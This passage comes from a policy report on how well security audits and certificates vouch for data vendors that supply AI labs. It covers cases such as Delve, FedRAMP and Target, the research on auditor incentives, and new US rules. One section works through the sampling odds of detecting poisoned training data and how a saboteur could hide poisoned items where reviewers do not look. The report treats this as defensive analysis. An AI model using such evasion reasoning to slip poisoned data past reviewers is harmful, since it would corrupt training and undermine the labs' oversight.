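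A client that needs a certificate to win a sale has little reason to complain that the audit was easy. Delve first offered DeepDelver's company a SOC 2 package for $15,000. When the company seemed ready to choose a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if Delve spent nothing on the audits, $6,000 would cover only $30 an hour for the penetration testers. DeepDelver admits that the company then knowingly adopted policies describing security measures it didn't have, because nobody had time to rewrite them.

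Delve's founders deny the allegations. According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company provides software and draft reports, while licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final versions. Delve also says that compliance companies use standard controls and templates, so some overlap is normal. Standardization would explain why many clients had the same controls, but not why their test results were the same, including the typing errors.

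Delve's better argument is that auditors could still change a draft. DeepDelver replies that the final reports matched the drafts except for a digital signature, and shows this for a few companies.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded more in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was dropping audit firms that didn't meet its standards, halting any automation that interacted with audits, and offering every active customer a free new audit. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its audit-tracking spreadsheet. DeepDelver says the spreadsheet was publicly accessible. Kaushik's statement does confirm that the spreadsheet came from Delve.

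Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it didn't name. It promised to act against any members who had broken professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations yet. Delve's corrections suggest that at least some of the audits were flawed, but they don't prove deliberate fraud.

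### Would an honest audit have saved LiteLLM?

LiteLLM got its certificates through Delve. In March 2026, attackers got in through a security scanner whose version LiteLLM hadn't pinned, and stole the company's publishing passwords. An honest auditor might have objected to how LiteLLM stored those passwords. But SOC 2 lets a company choose most of its own controls and doesn't specifically require it to pin software versions. An auditor might even have counted the scanner in LiteLLM's favour, as evidence that the company looked for security flaws.

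A second Delve customer had a serious breach. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reported that Delve had handled the certifications of Context AI, a startup that trains AI agents. Context AI's incident led to a data breach at the web-hosting company Vercel. Context AI's account of the incident describes a consumer office product that it kept separate from the one it sells to businesses. Even an honestly issued certificate for the business product might not have covered the consumer one.

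Two breaches are also too few to show that Delve's customers were unusually insecure. Delve said it had more than 1,700 customers, so if 1 per cent of them had a publicised breach in an average year, there would be about 17 breaches a year. Nobody seems to have compared Delve's customers with similar companies that had honest audits, which would be necessary to know whether bad audits made a difference.

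In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification with help from Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. A good audit could find weaknesses that the earlier one missed, but it couldn't guarantee that the next free program LiteLLM installs is safe.

### The Pentagon's digital escorts

An assessor can truthfully confirm that a control works even when that control does little to reduce the main danger. The Pentagon requires the people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft, which runs cloud systems for the Pentagon, has large operations in China, India and the European Union. About a decade ago it began using "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances who carried out instructions from engineers abroad.

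ProPublica described in 2025 how foreign engineers worked on the government's cloud through escorts. The engineer, who couldn't log in to the system, briefly described a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort copied the engineer's commands and pasted them into the cloud. Escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a harmful command. An assessor checking the login records would have seen only cleared workers in the United States, although engineers in China had written some of the commands.

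In a letter published by his office, Senator Cotton acknowledged that the arrangement "technically meets the requirement that U.S. citizens handle sensitive data". He was still worried, because Chinese state hackers had repeatedly targeted US officials through Microsoft's systems. Microsoft said it monitored the work tightly and had other protections in place.

Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. But ProPublica found that the security plan Microsoft submitted to the Pentagon did not mention its operations in China or any foreign engineers. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that Microsoft may also have misled the outside firms responsible for security screening. An assessor working from such a plan will probably leave the engineers out of the tests too. Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice the arrangement, according to ProPublica.

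Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems in July 2025, soon after the first report. In August Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and would require an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers. The department began a separate investigation into whether the programme had harmed the code in its cloud systems. In September it banned its vendors from using China-based personnel, ProPublica reported.

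There appears to be no public evidence that any of the engineers planted harmful code. The ban leaves part of the weakness in place, since an escort who can't recognise a bad command will miss it wherever the engineer is based. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts or replace the Chinese engineers with others outside the United States.

A data vendor could have the same problem if it screens every expert who has a login, but an unscreened friend or a chatbot writes the graders that an expert uploads. A lab that wants to control this risk has to ask who wrote the work as well as who logged in.

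### FedRAMP approves a system it couldn't assess

GCC High is Microsoft's suite of online office services for sensitive government data. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation into how it got through FedRAMP, based on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP's reviewers received it that April. They asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted and decrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft said producing them for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that still left out the details they wanted. One reviewer said they never got past Exchange, the email service.

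By October 2023 FedRAMP had held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft and spent 480 hours on the review. That is 12 weeks' work for one person, which is not much for such a large product. FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. Microsoft objected, as did the Justice Department, which was already using the product.

A new team restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024. It reviewed only two of the product's many services and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, but attached conditions and warned of unknown risks in a cover report. Its reviewers had noted that a refusal would affect several agencies that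 already relied on the product.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation but had to guess what the reviewers wanted because FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The complaint is partly fair, but FedRAMP did supply a template, and its reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided the same kind of detail. ProPublica doesn't report a break-in at GCC High, and a system that nobody has fully assessed may still be secure. But an agency that sees an official approval will reasonably assume that the system was fully assessed.

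Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessors. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two of these firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns confidentially, because they might not want to put them in a report for a paying client. Kratos stands by its official recommendation and denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. The agency that houses FedRAMP says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who behave professionally.

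Each party could also cite another's work. Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. FedRAMP's parent agency now says the programme exists to give other agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. But those agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so they rely on the provider's claims and the assessor it paid.

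Assessors also depend on what the client shows them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee over the company's government cloud platform. Prosecutors allege that she hid the platform's faults from outside assessors and told others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it brought the matter to the government.

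FedRAMP's biggest mistake was probably letting agencies use Microsoft's GCC High during its review, because by the end the product was harder to refuse than to approve. Microsoft doesn't let its own new suppliers start this early. A lab that lets a data vendor begin before its security review is finished could also find the vendor hard to refuse, especially if a training run already depends on the vendor's tasks.

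### The stolen key from 2016

FedRAMP had earlier authorised GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud. In 2023 Chinese state hackers got into it and stole data and emails from the commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and other senior officials. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its report on the wider attack on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

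The board explained that the hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that someone had logged in. With it, they could forge proof of a login without a password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. The company had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and needed to overhaul its security culture. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

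Anyone with a list of the company's keys could have found the old one in minutes by sorting them by date, but an assessor examining the government service would have had little reason to check the consumer system it belonged to. The State Department discovered the attack by monitoring its own email logs. A lab can similarly monitor what each vendor's login is used to access on the lab's systems, even if the vendor's auditor hasn't found every weakness.

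### Who checks the assessors?

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2025 that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising CMMC assessment firms. The department had no quality check to ensure that every authorised firm met all the requirements, so a supplier's certificate might come from an assessor whose qualifications nobody had fully verified. The audit couldn't show whether any of these firms had done poor work, because the main CMMC rules had taken effect only the month before.

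American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which an accountant from another firm examines a selection of their past audits. A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file may not notice that the auditor copied it. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance on this problem. Under the new guidance, a firm's audits do not meet professional standards if it gives different clients identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests without responding to each client's risks.

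Under the guidance, a peer reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, may compare several SOC 2 audits from different partners, often about five. If the reports in the Delve leak were as similar as DeepDelver alleges, comparing two would have been enough to notice. The AICPA also has specialists recheck some of the peer reviewers' work. But a firm found to have done bad audits may only have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed work, and neither step involves warning the customers who relied on the old reports.

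Lema AI, a security company, also points out that a new audit firm can sell reports before any peer review has tested its work. A lab can ask a vendor for the auditor's name, its licence and the date of its last peer review. A lab with twenty data vendors can also check their SOC 2 reports for identical test results, which would take an afternoon.

### Target's two-month-old certificate

The American retailer Target obtained its certificate under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. In November, intruders entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and put malware on its tills. They copied about 40 million card numbers between 27 November and 15 December.

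Target's monitoring software raised an alarm about the malware on 30 November. The company did not act on it, and federal officials contacted Target about the theft nearly two weeks later. An assessor visiting in September could have confirmed that the software was running and that someone was assigned to watch it, but could not have known how staff would respond to an alarm in the busiest shopping week of the year.

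Yearly certificates do go out of date, and critics often cite Target as an example, but its certificate was only about two months old when the company was breached. Even quarterly renewal might not have helped. A surprise drill probably would have been more useful. A tester could place a harmless imitation of malware on a till and time the response.

### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

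Certification may still be effective despite these cases. Certified companies may suffer fewer breaches than others, and a list of famous failures leaves out the attacks that certified companies stopped.

The British government says that organisations with the five basic technical protections in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. HITRUST, an American certification body used mainly in health care, reported breaches in 0.59 per cent of its certified environments in 2024. Both bodies are promoting their own schemes, and careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. The difference in claims is large enough that the basic measures probably help, but the figures can't separate the effect of the measures from the effect of the certificate.

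For years, Verizon's investigators reported that no company they examined after a card breach had fully complied with the payment card security standard at the time. But they judged compliance after the breach, when they knew where to look. A company like Target could therefore hold a valid certificate in September and be judged non-compliant in December. Such findings make the standard look good, but they don't help a customer who had only the certificate to rely on.

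Security rating companies instead scan an organisation's internet connections from outside, without its cooperation, and give it a score. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether outside measurements could predict security incidents. They combined 258 measurements, such as badly configured servers and spam from a company's network, with more than 1,000 incident reports. Their method correctly flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of those that didn't.

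That is a strong result, but breaches are rare, so most of the warnings would be false. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 suppliers will have a breach in the coming year. The method would flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980, so about 16 per cent of its warnings would be right. A lab could use this list to decide which suppliers to inspect first, but it shouldn't use it to decide which to drop. The method would also have less to measure at a fifteen-person startup that does all its work on a rented cloud service.

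There appears to be no comparable public evidence for SOC 2 or CMMC. These studies all count break-ins and similar incidents, so they don't show whether a certified vendor is any less likely to deliver a broken grader.

The evidence is more useful for choosing a vendor than for deciding whether to require certificates from all of them. When a lab is choosing between two vendors, it doesn't much matter whether the certificate made one of them safer or only reflects careful management. Once the lab requires a certificate from every vendor, the careless ones will get one too, probably the cheapest they can find. DeepDelver's employer paid $6,000 for its certificates. Having a certificate will then be only weak evidence that a vendor's managers are careful.

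## How deep must an audit go to find a fault?

An assessor can look for a fault in the wrong place, see it without recognising it, or find it and leave it out of the report. A deeper audit helps with the first two problems, but the third depends mostly on who chooses and pays the assessor.

### Seven ways to check one promise

Suppose a data vendor promises that a second person reviews every change to a grader before the lab receives it. The lab could simply ask, or it could pay someone to sneak a bad grader past the reviewer, and there are several options in between. Published prices are scarce, but the Pentagon's CMMC rule in the Federal Register assumes about $260 an hour for an outside assessor. At that rate, the labour would cost roughly this:

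| Check | What it could find | What it would miss | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | An honest vendor with no such rule | A false or mistaken answer | $500 for two hours |
| Certificate | A vendor too disorganised to get one | Anything outside its scope, perhaps including the graders | $130 to read it, though the vendor pays far more to get it |
| Document review | A written rule that exempts urgent fixes | Staff who ignore the rule | $4,000 for two days |
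| Sampled tests | Reviews that staff often skip | Rare lapses, and careless reviews with a proper record | $10,000 for a week |
| On-site inspection | A reviewer who approves forty changes in ten minutes | What people do when nobody is watching | $12,000 for two people for three days, plus travel |
| Live attack | A reviewer who doesn't notice a bad grader | Weaknesses the testers didn't try | $52,000 for 200 hours, or $375,000 for three people for 12 weeks |
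| Continuous monitoring | Every change without an approval, within minutes | Approvals that nobody thought about | $10,000 for a week to write the program, then upkeep |

The questionnaire is worth sending even though a vendor can lie. It shows which honest vendors have never thought about the problem, and a false written answer helps the lab if it ends up in court with the vendor.

An on-site inspection is less reliable than it looks, because a manager can hide a fault for the day of the visit, for example by unlocking an emergency exit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified under a respected labour standard in 2012. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

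The Pentagon estimates that a CMMC Level 2 self-assessment costs a small company $37,196 over three years, a little over a third of the cost of an outside assessment. About $31,000 of the outside assessment's cost pays for 120 hours of work by a team of three assessors. They have 320 points to check, which leaves about 22 minutes for each, including planning and writing the report. In that time they can look at a setting and ask someone about it, but not test it by attacking it.

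Cloud providers have paid much more. Federal Times reported that four providers that went through an older FedRAMP process spent an average of $500,000 on outside assessment and $1 million a year on continuous monitoring. FedScoop's *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized* reports that their total costs ranged from a little under $500,000 to a little over $4 million. More recent averages are hard to find, partly because providers hire their assessors directly. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* acknowledges that the program had no insight into the fees and proposes requiring both providers and assessors to report them.

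### Depth and breadth

NIST's guidance for assessors treats depth and coverage as separate choices. An assessor with a week could read three graders line by line but would miss any fault in the others. Running a quick test on a thousand graders in the same week would miss subtle faults.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-level scale for audits of the AI labs themselves. At the lowest level, a small team tests one AI system for a few weeks and takes most of what the company says on trust. At the second, auditors spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, interviewing staff and reading internal records. They can catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are typical.

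The third level adds years of continuous access and the right to examine anything. The fourth is meant for a company determined to cheat, and includes surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second and several million dollars a year for the top two. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

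A data vendor is a much simpler company than a frontier lab, so a thorough audit of one should cost less. But in either case, it is a mistake to judge the whole company from a thorough examination of one part. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company with a well-protected public product and poorly protected training systems. Judging a data vendor by a SOC 2 report that covers only its recruiting website would be the same mistake.

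Audit results also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving things like management once or twice a year, reviewing major changes when they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems continuously. A finding should expire automatically when the conditions behind it change. For example, if a vendor moved its graders to a new cloud account in March, a January report on the old account would no longer count.

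### What a sample can miss

If staff skip the second review on 5 per cent of grader changes and an assessor checks 25 changes at random, the chance that all 25 look fine is 0.95^25, or about 28 per cent. More generally, if a share p of the items is faulty and the assessor checks n of them, the chance of missing every fault is

(1 − p)^n

Cutting the 28 per cent chance of missing the fault to 5 per cent takes 59 checks, or 299 if staff skip only 1 per cent of reviews. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives a quick approximation of either number. The formula assumes that the assessor draws at random from the complete list and recognises every fault in the sample. The second assumption is reasonable for a missing approval, because anyone can see an empty box.

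Poisoned data is harder to recognise. Suppose a delivery of 100,000 items includes 250 poisoned ones, the number of documents that was enough in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. If the lab checks 1,000 items at random and recognises any poison on sight, it has about an 8 per cent chance (0.9975^1,000) of missing all the poisoned items. If it recognises only one poisoned item in ten, each check has a 0.025 per cent chance of finding poison, and the chance of missing all of them rises to about 78 per cent (0.99975^1,000).

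To get that down to 5 per cent, the lab would need about 12,000 checks. At 15 minutes each, they would take 3,000 hours and cost about $780,000 at the Pentagon's rate. A set of 100,000 tasks at $200 each costs $20 million, so the checks would add about 4 per cent to the price.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer has an independent one-in-ten chance of recognising each poisoned item they check. But all 250 might use the same trick, which perhaps only one reviewer in ten would understand. A randomly chosen reviewer would then have about a 91 per cent chance of missing every poisoned item in 1,000 checks, and more checks by the same person couldn't bring that below 90 per cent. The lab would do better to add a second reviewer with a different background.

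A saboteur can also choose where to put the bad items. If the lab's reviewers never sample the Japanese tasks because none of them reads Japanese, a saboteur who knows this will put all 250 there, and the reviewers will miss them no matter how many English tasks they read. The lab should therefore draw its sample from the whole delivery, and only after the vendor has handed everything over.

A saboteur is also harder to catch when they use fewer poisoned items. If 100 were enough, an auditor who checked 1,000 items would miss them all about 37 per cent of the time, even if the auditor recognised every poisoned item they saw.

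Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they check whether someone has removed material from a store. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who empties as few containers as possible, because a random sample is then less likely to include an emptied one. The operator could instead take a little from many containers, which a simple count would not reveal.

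Nuclear inspectors work at several depths, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. They look for missing items, then weigh some items or measure their radiation, with an uncertainty of 1 to 10 per cent. They send a few samples for chemical analysis, which is accurate to between 0.1 and 1 per cent. An AI lab could check graders in a similar way. It could use a program to confirm that every grader runs, have a model try to cheat on a few thousand, and have an expert spend a day on each of perhaps twenty.

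No sample can prove that a delivery is clean. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) says that inspectors can show only that a pest infestation is below a certain level, with a certain confidence. It says inspectors commonly want 99 per cent confidence for plants meant for planting, but only 80 to 95 per cent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. Presumably this is because a pest on a growing plant has time to spread. A lab could similarly require more confidence for data it will train on than for data it will use in a single test.

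The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) lists the level of infestation to detect, the confidence level, and the efficacy of detection as separate parameters. A supply contract that contains only a promise to "inspect a sample" specifies none of these.

### Paying auditors to be accurate

The arithmetic doesn't help if the auditor makes up the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have had to hire a certified auditor since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator, which can decertify auditors who file false reports.

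The plants chose and paid these auditors, who competed fiercely on price. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced "back-checks", usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors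 got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, with 73 per cent just below it. Back-checks found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The new system made these false readings about 80 per cent less likely.

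Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest firms. Plants under the new system also cut their actual pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the money mattered, but they did not assign that change at random. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Back-checks alone, for example, would be a weak incentive if a plant could still choose a lenient auditor the following year.

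### Who seeks a certificate?

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined the companies that seek certificates. In the 2000s, websites could pay for a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of privacy practices. Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware.

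By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the 528,457 sites without it. The gap narrowed but remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The TRUSTe seal probably didn't make any site worse. A site that planned to send junk mail had more to gain from looking respectable than an honest site did. TRUSTe earned its fees from the sites it certified, relied heavily on their own descriptions of their practices, and had revoked two certificates in ten years.

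TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that about 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. That may well be true, but its rules neither limited how much email a site could send nor forbade spyware. TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were partly measuring different things, and a visitor who saw the seal was unlikely to know what TRUSTe had measured.

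BBBOnLine, a certifier that examined applicants in more detail, did better. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal (1 per cent) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be chance. The detailed examinations caused a backlog. BBBOnLine's website reported only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote his draft, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. The Pentagon had a similar problem with CMMC, whose demanding assessment needed more assessors than existed.

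### Returning auditors and paying suppliers

International brands also send auditors to the factories that make their clothes, toys and electronics. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. By comparing audits of the same factory, they could rule out fixed differences between factories, such as size and industry.

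Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, an average of 5.9 rather than 6.5. They reported 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. All-male teams found fewer violations than all-female or mixed ones. Auditors found slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but that difference could be chance.

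Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they can't show that the longer reports were the accurate ones. They also did not assign auditors or payers at random, although the firm said it chose its teams mainly by language and availability.

Payment had a much smaller effect here than the whole package had in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the auditing firm also wanted to keep the brands' business, and the brands nearly always decided which factories it would visit. If the same holds for AI, a data vendor paying for its own audit may matter less, provided that the lab picks the auditor and reads the report.

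### Do the results apply to security audits?

None of the three studies looked at security audits. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on alternatives to having the audited company pay. They mention insurers, industry levies and regulator-run funds as possible sources of money, but don't recommend any of them yet.

The Gujarat results probably apply best to checks that a second auditor can repeat. That auditor can try to cheat the same fifty graders, or test whether a login still requires a second proof of identity, and compare the results with the first auditor's. A judgement that a company manages its risks adequately is harder to repeat, so a lab that wanted back-checks would have to ask auditors to rely more on measurements than on such judgements.

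Better incentives also do more to prevent lying than to improve skill. Auditors in Gujarat had standard equipment that gave accurate readings if they used it. No such instrument exists for poisoned data, so an honest, well-paid auditor could pass a bad delivery because neither the auditor nor the vendor knew anything was wrong. Paying for accuracy might make this worse if the back-checker missed the same faults, because their results would match and the auditor would earn the bonus.

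The plants had good reason to fear an accurate report, because in the year before the trial the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10 per cent of the plants that submitted audits. A lab that depends on one vendor for specialist doctors can't credibly threaten a similar penalty, so the vendor may ignore even an accurate report.

Edelman's result applies less directly here, because a lab can read an audit report and call the auditor, whereas most web users saw only a logo. It is still a reason for caution about any scheme that lets vendors choose the certificate that is easiest to get, as Delve's customers allegedly could.

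The evidence on returning auditors conflicts with some of the advice. At their third level, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to stay for several years, with monitoring throughout so that the auditors are unlikely to miss an important change. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the people who carry out the audits. A lab could do both by keeping the same firm and changing some of its team each year. Gujarat's stricter rules don't let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

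### The auditor becomes another holder of secrets

An auditor who tests a vendor's graders has to read them, and can learn from them what the lab wants its next model to do. A deep audit may also require logins, system logs and a list of known weaknesses, all of which would be very useful to a thief. An auditor with this access needs at least as much security as the vendor.

Suppose a lab has 20 vendors, each with its own auditor, and each auditor independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is about 18 per cent. If one firm audits all 20 vendors, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but a single breach could expose information about all of them. A pooled audit for several rival labs has the same drawback, and the auditor's staff could also carry what they learn from one lab to another.

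Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on laptops that the company monitors, and giving each auditor only part of the material. Splitting the material limits what any one auditor can leak but makes it harder to see how the parts fit together, so somebody still has to combine the findings. Software may eventually help auditors run tests without exposing either side's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, PySyft, which uses protected areas of a chip, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

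CMMC has a simpler method for documents. Assessors normally leave the evidence with the company, which must keep it for six years. The company computes a hash of each file, and the assessors upload the list of names and hashes to a Pentagon database. In a later dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes to see whether anyone has changed the files, though a matching hash doesn't show that a file's original contents were true.

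A lab could adapt this by having auditors test graders on the vendor's own machines and take away only the results and the hashes. The auditors would still remember what they had read, so the lab would also need confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before the auditors could work for a competitor.

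## What rules and contracts bind data suppliers to AI labs now?

Few public rules specifically target companies that sell training data to AI labs. Privacy law applies to these companies because they hold workers' records. Most AI law applies to the lab and affects a data vendor only if the lab passes on a duty through a contract, and these contracts are private.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach a data vendor? |
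|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the US defense act for 2026 | Companies with Pentagon contracts for AI, once the Pentagon writes the rules | Not yet, later perhaps through the lab |
| US government clause on buying language models, October 2026 | Companies that sell the models to federal agencies | Through the lab, if the vendor handles government data |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Labs | Through the lab |
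| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of those systems and their suppliers | Directly, but only for that work |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Hardly at all |
| Privacy and breach-notification laws | Companies that hold personal data | Directly |
| Official guidance on AI data security | Nobody | Only if a lab puts it in a contract |

### Section 1513 of the defense act

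Congress came close to regulating training data in section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, theft, and supply chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". Its strictest requirements, for the most capable AI systems, must protect them at a level similar to national security systems, the networks the government uses for intelligence and military command.

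The definition of what needs protecting includes source code, model weights, "data used in the development of such system" and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. A data vendor's worked examples clearly count as development data, and Irregular's tests probably count as evaluation software.

However, the duties apply only to a "covered entity", which must have its own agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host the AI. A lab that sells its model to the Pentagon qualifies, but a vendor that sells tasks to the lab doesn't, even though the law treats the tasks as part of the protected technology.

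The rules would therefore reach a typical vendor only through a flow-down clause, which section 1513 neither requires nor forbids. In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), the law firm Freshfields predicts that the new requirements will extend deep into the supply chain regardless of company size, as CMMC's do. The prediction is plausible because section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build the framework onto existing schemes such as CMMC and to amend its purchasing rules (DFARS) or take similar action.

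But copying CMMC's flow-down clause wouldn't be enough. The clause applies only to subcontractors that receive the government's information, and someone who writes bug-fixing tasks for a commercial model never receives any. To cover that person's employer, the Pentagon would need a different trigger, such as the ability to change what a model learns. That trigger would bring in many small firms and freelancers, so the Pentagon would also have to decide how little it could reasonably require of each one.

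Under the law, the requirements should fit the particular task a company performs, and the Pentagon must weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI development. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the research organisation LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suspect that the Pentagon will usually favour speed. They point to a January 2026 strategy memo in which the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

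Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Congress asked only for a progress update by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a framework or a proposed contract rule, and it isn't clear whether Congress got its update. CMMC also began with a provision in a defense act, passed in December 2019, and took almost six years to reach contracts. CMMC's outside assessments are now suspended, so a framework built on the current scheme would mostly leave contractors to judge their own defences against data poisoning.

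Other parts of the same act address AI security but do not bind suppliers. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the AI systems the Pentagon itself uses, and section 6601 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on weak points in the AI supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon was also due to give Congress a review of its AI security by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The review was supposed to identify gaps and recommend new powers, so it might lead to rules for suppliers.

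The act's ban on certain foreign AI could affect some suppliers sooner. The ban covers models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, and Freshfields expects that even subcontractors will have to certify that they don't use these models on defense or intelligence contracts. For example, an environment provider might use a free DeepSeek model to play the customers in a simulated shop. This work probably wouldn't count as performing a defense contract if the shop were for a lab's general commercial model, but it might if the shop were for a version the lab was adapting for the Pentagon.

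### The government's new AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, has moved faster than the Pentagon. It published a draft contract clause on AI in March 2026, a second draft in June and a final version in the autumn. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a temporary departure from the agency's normal purchasing rules. It remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

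The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is an important feature, and government data goes into or comes out of that model. It doesn't normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the seller must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI that processes government data. The clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract.

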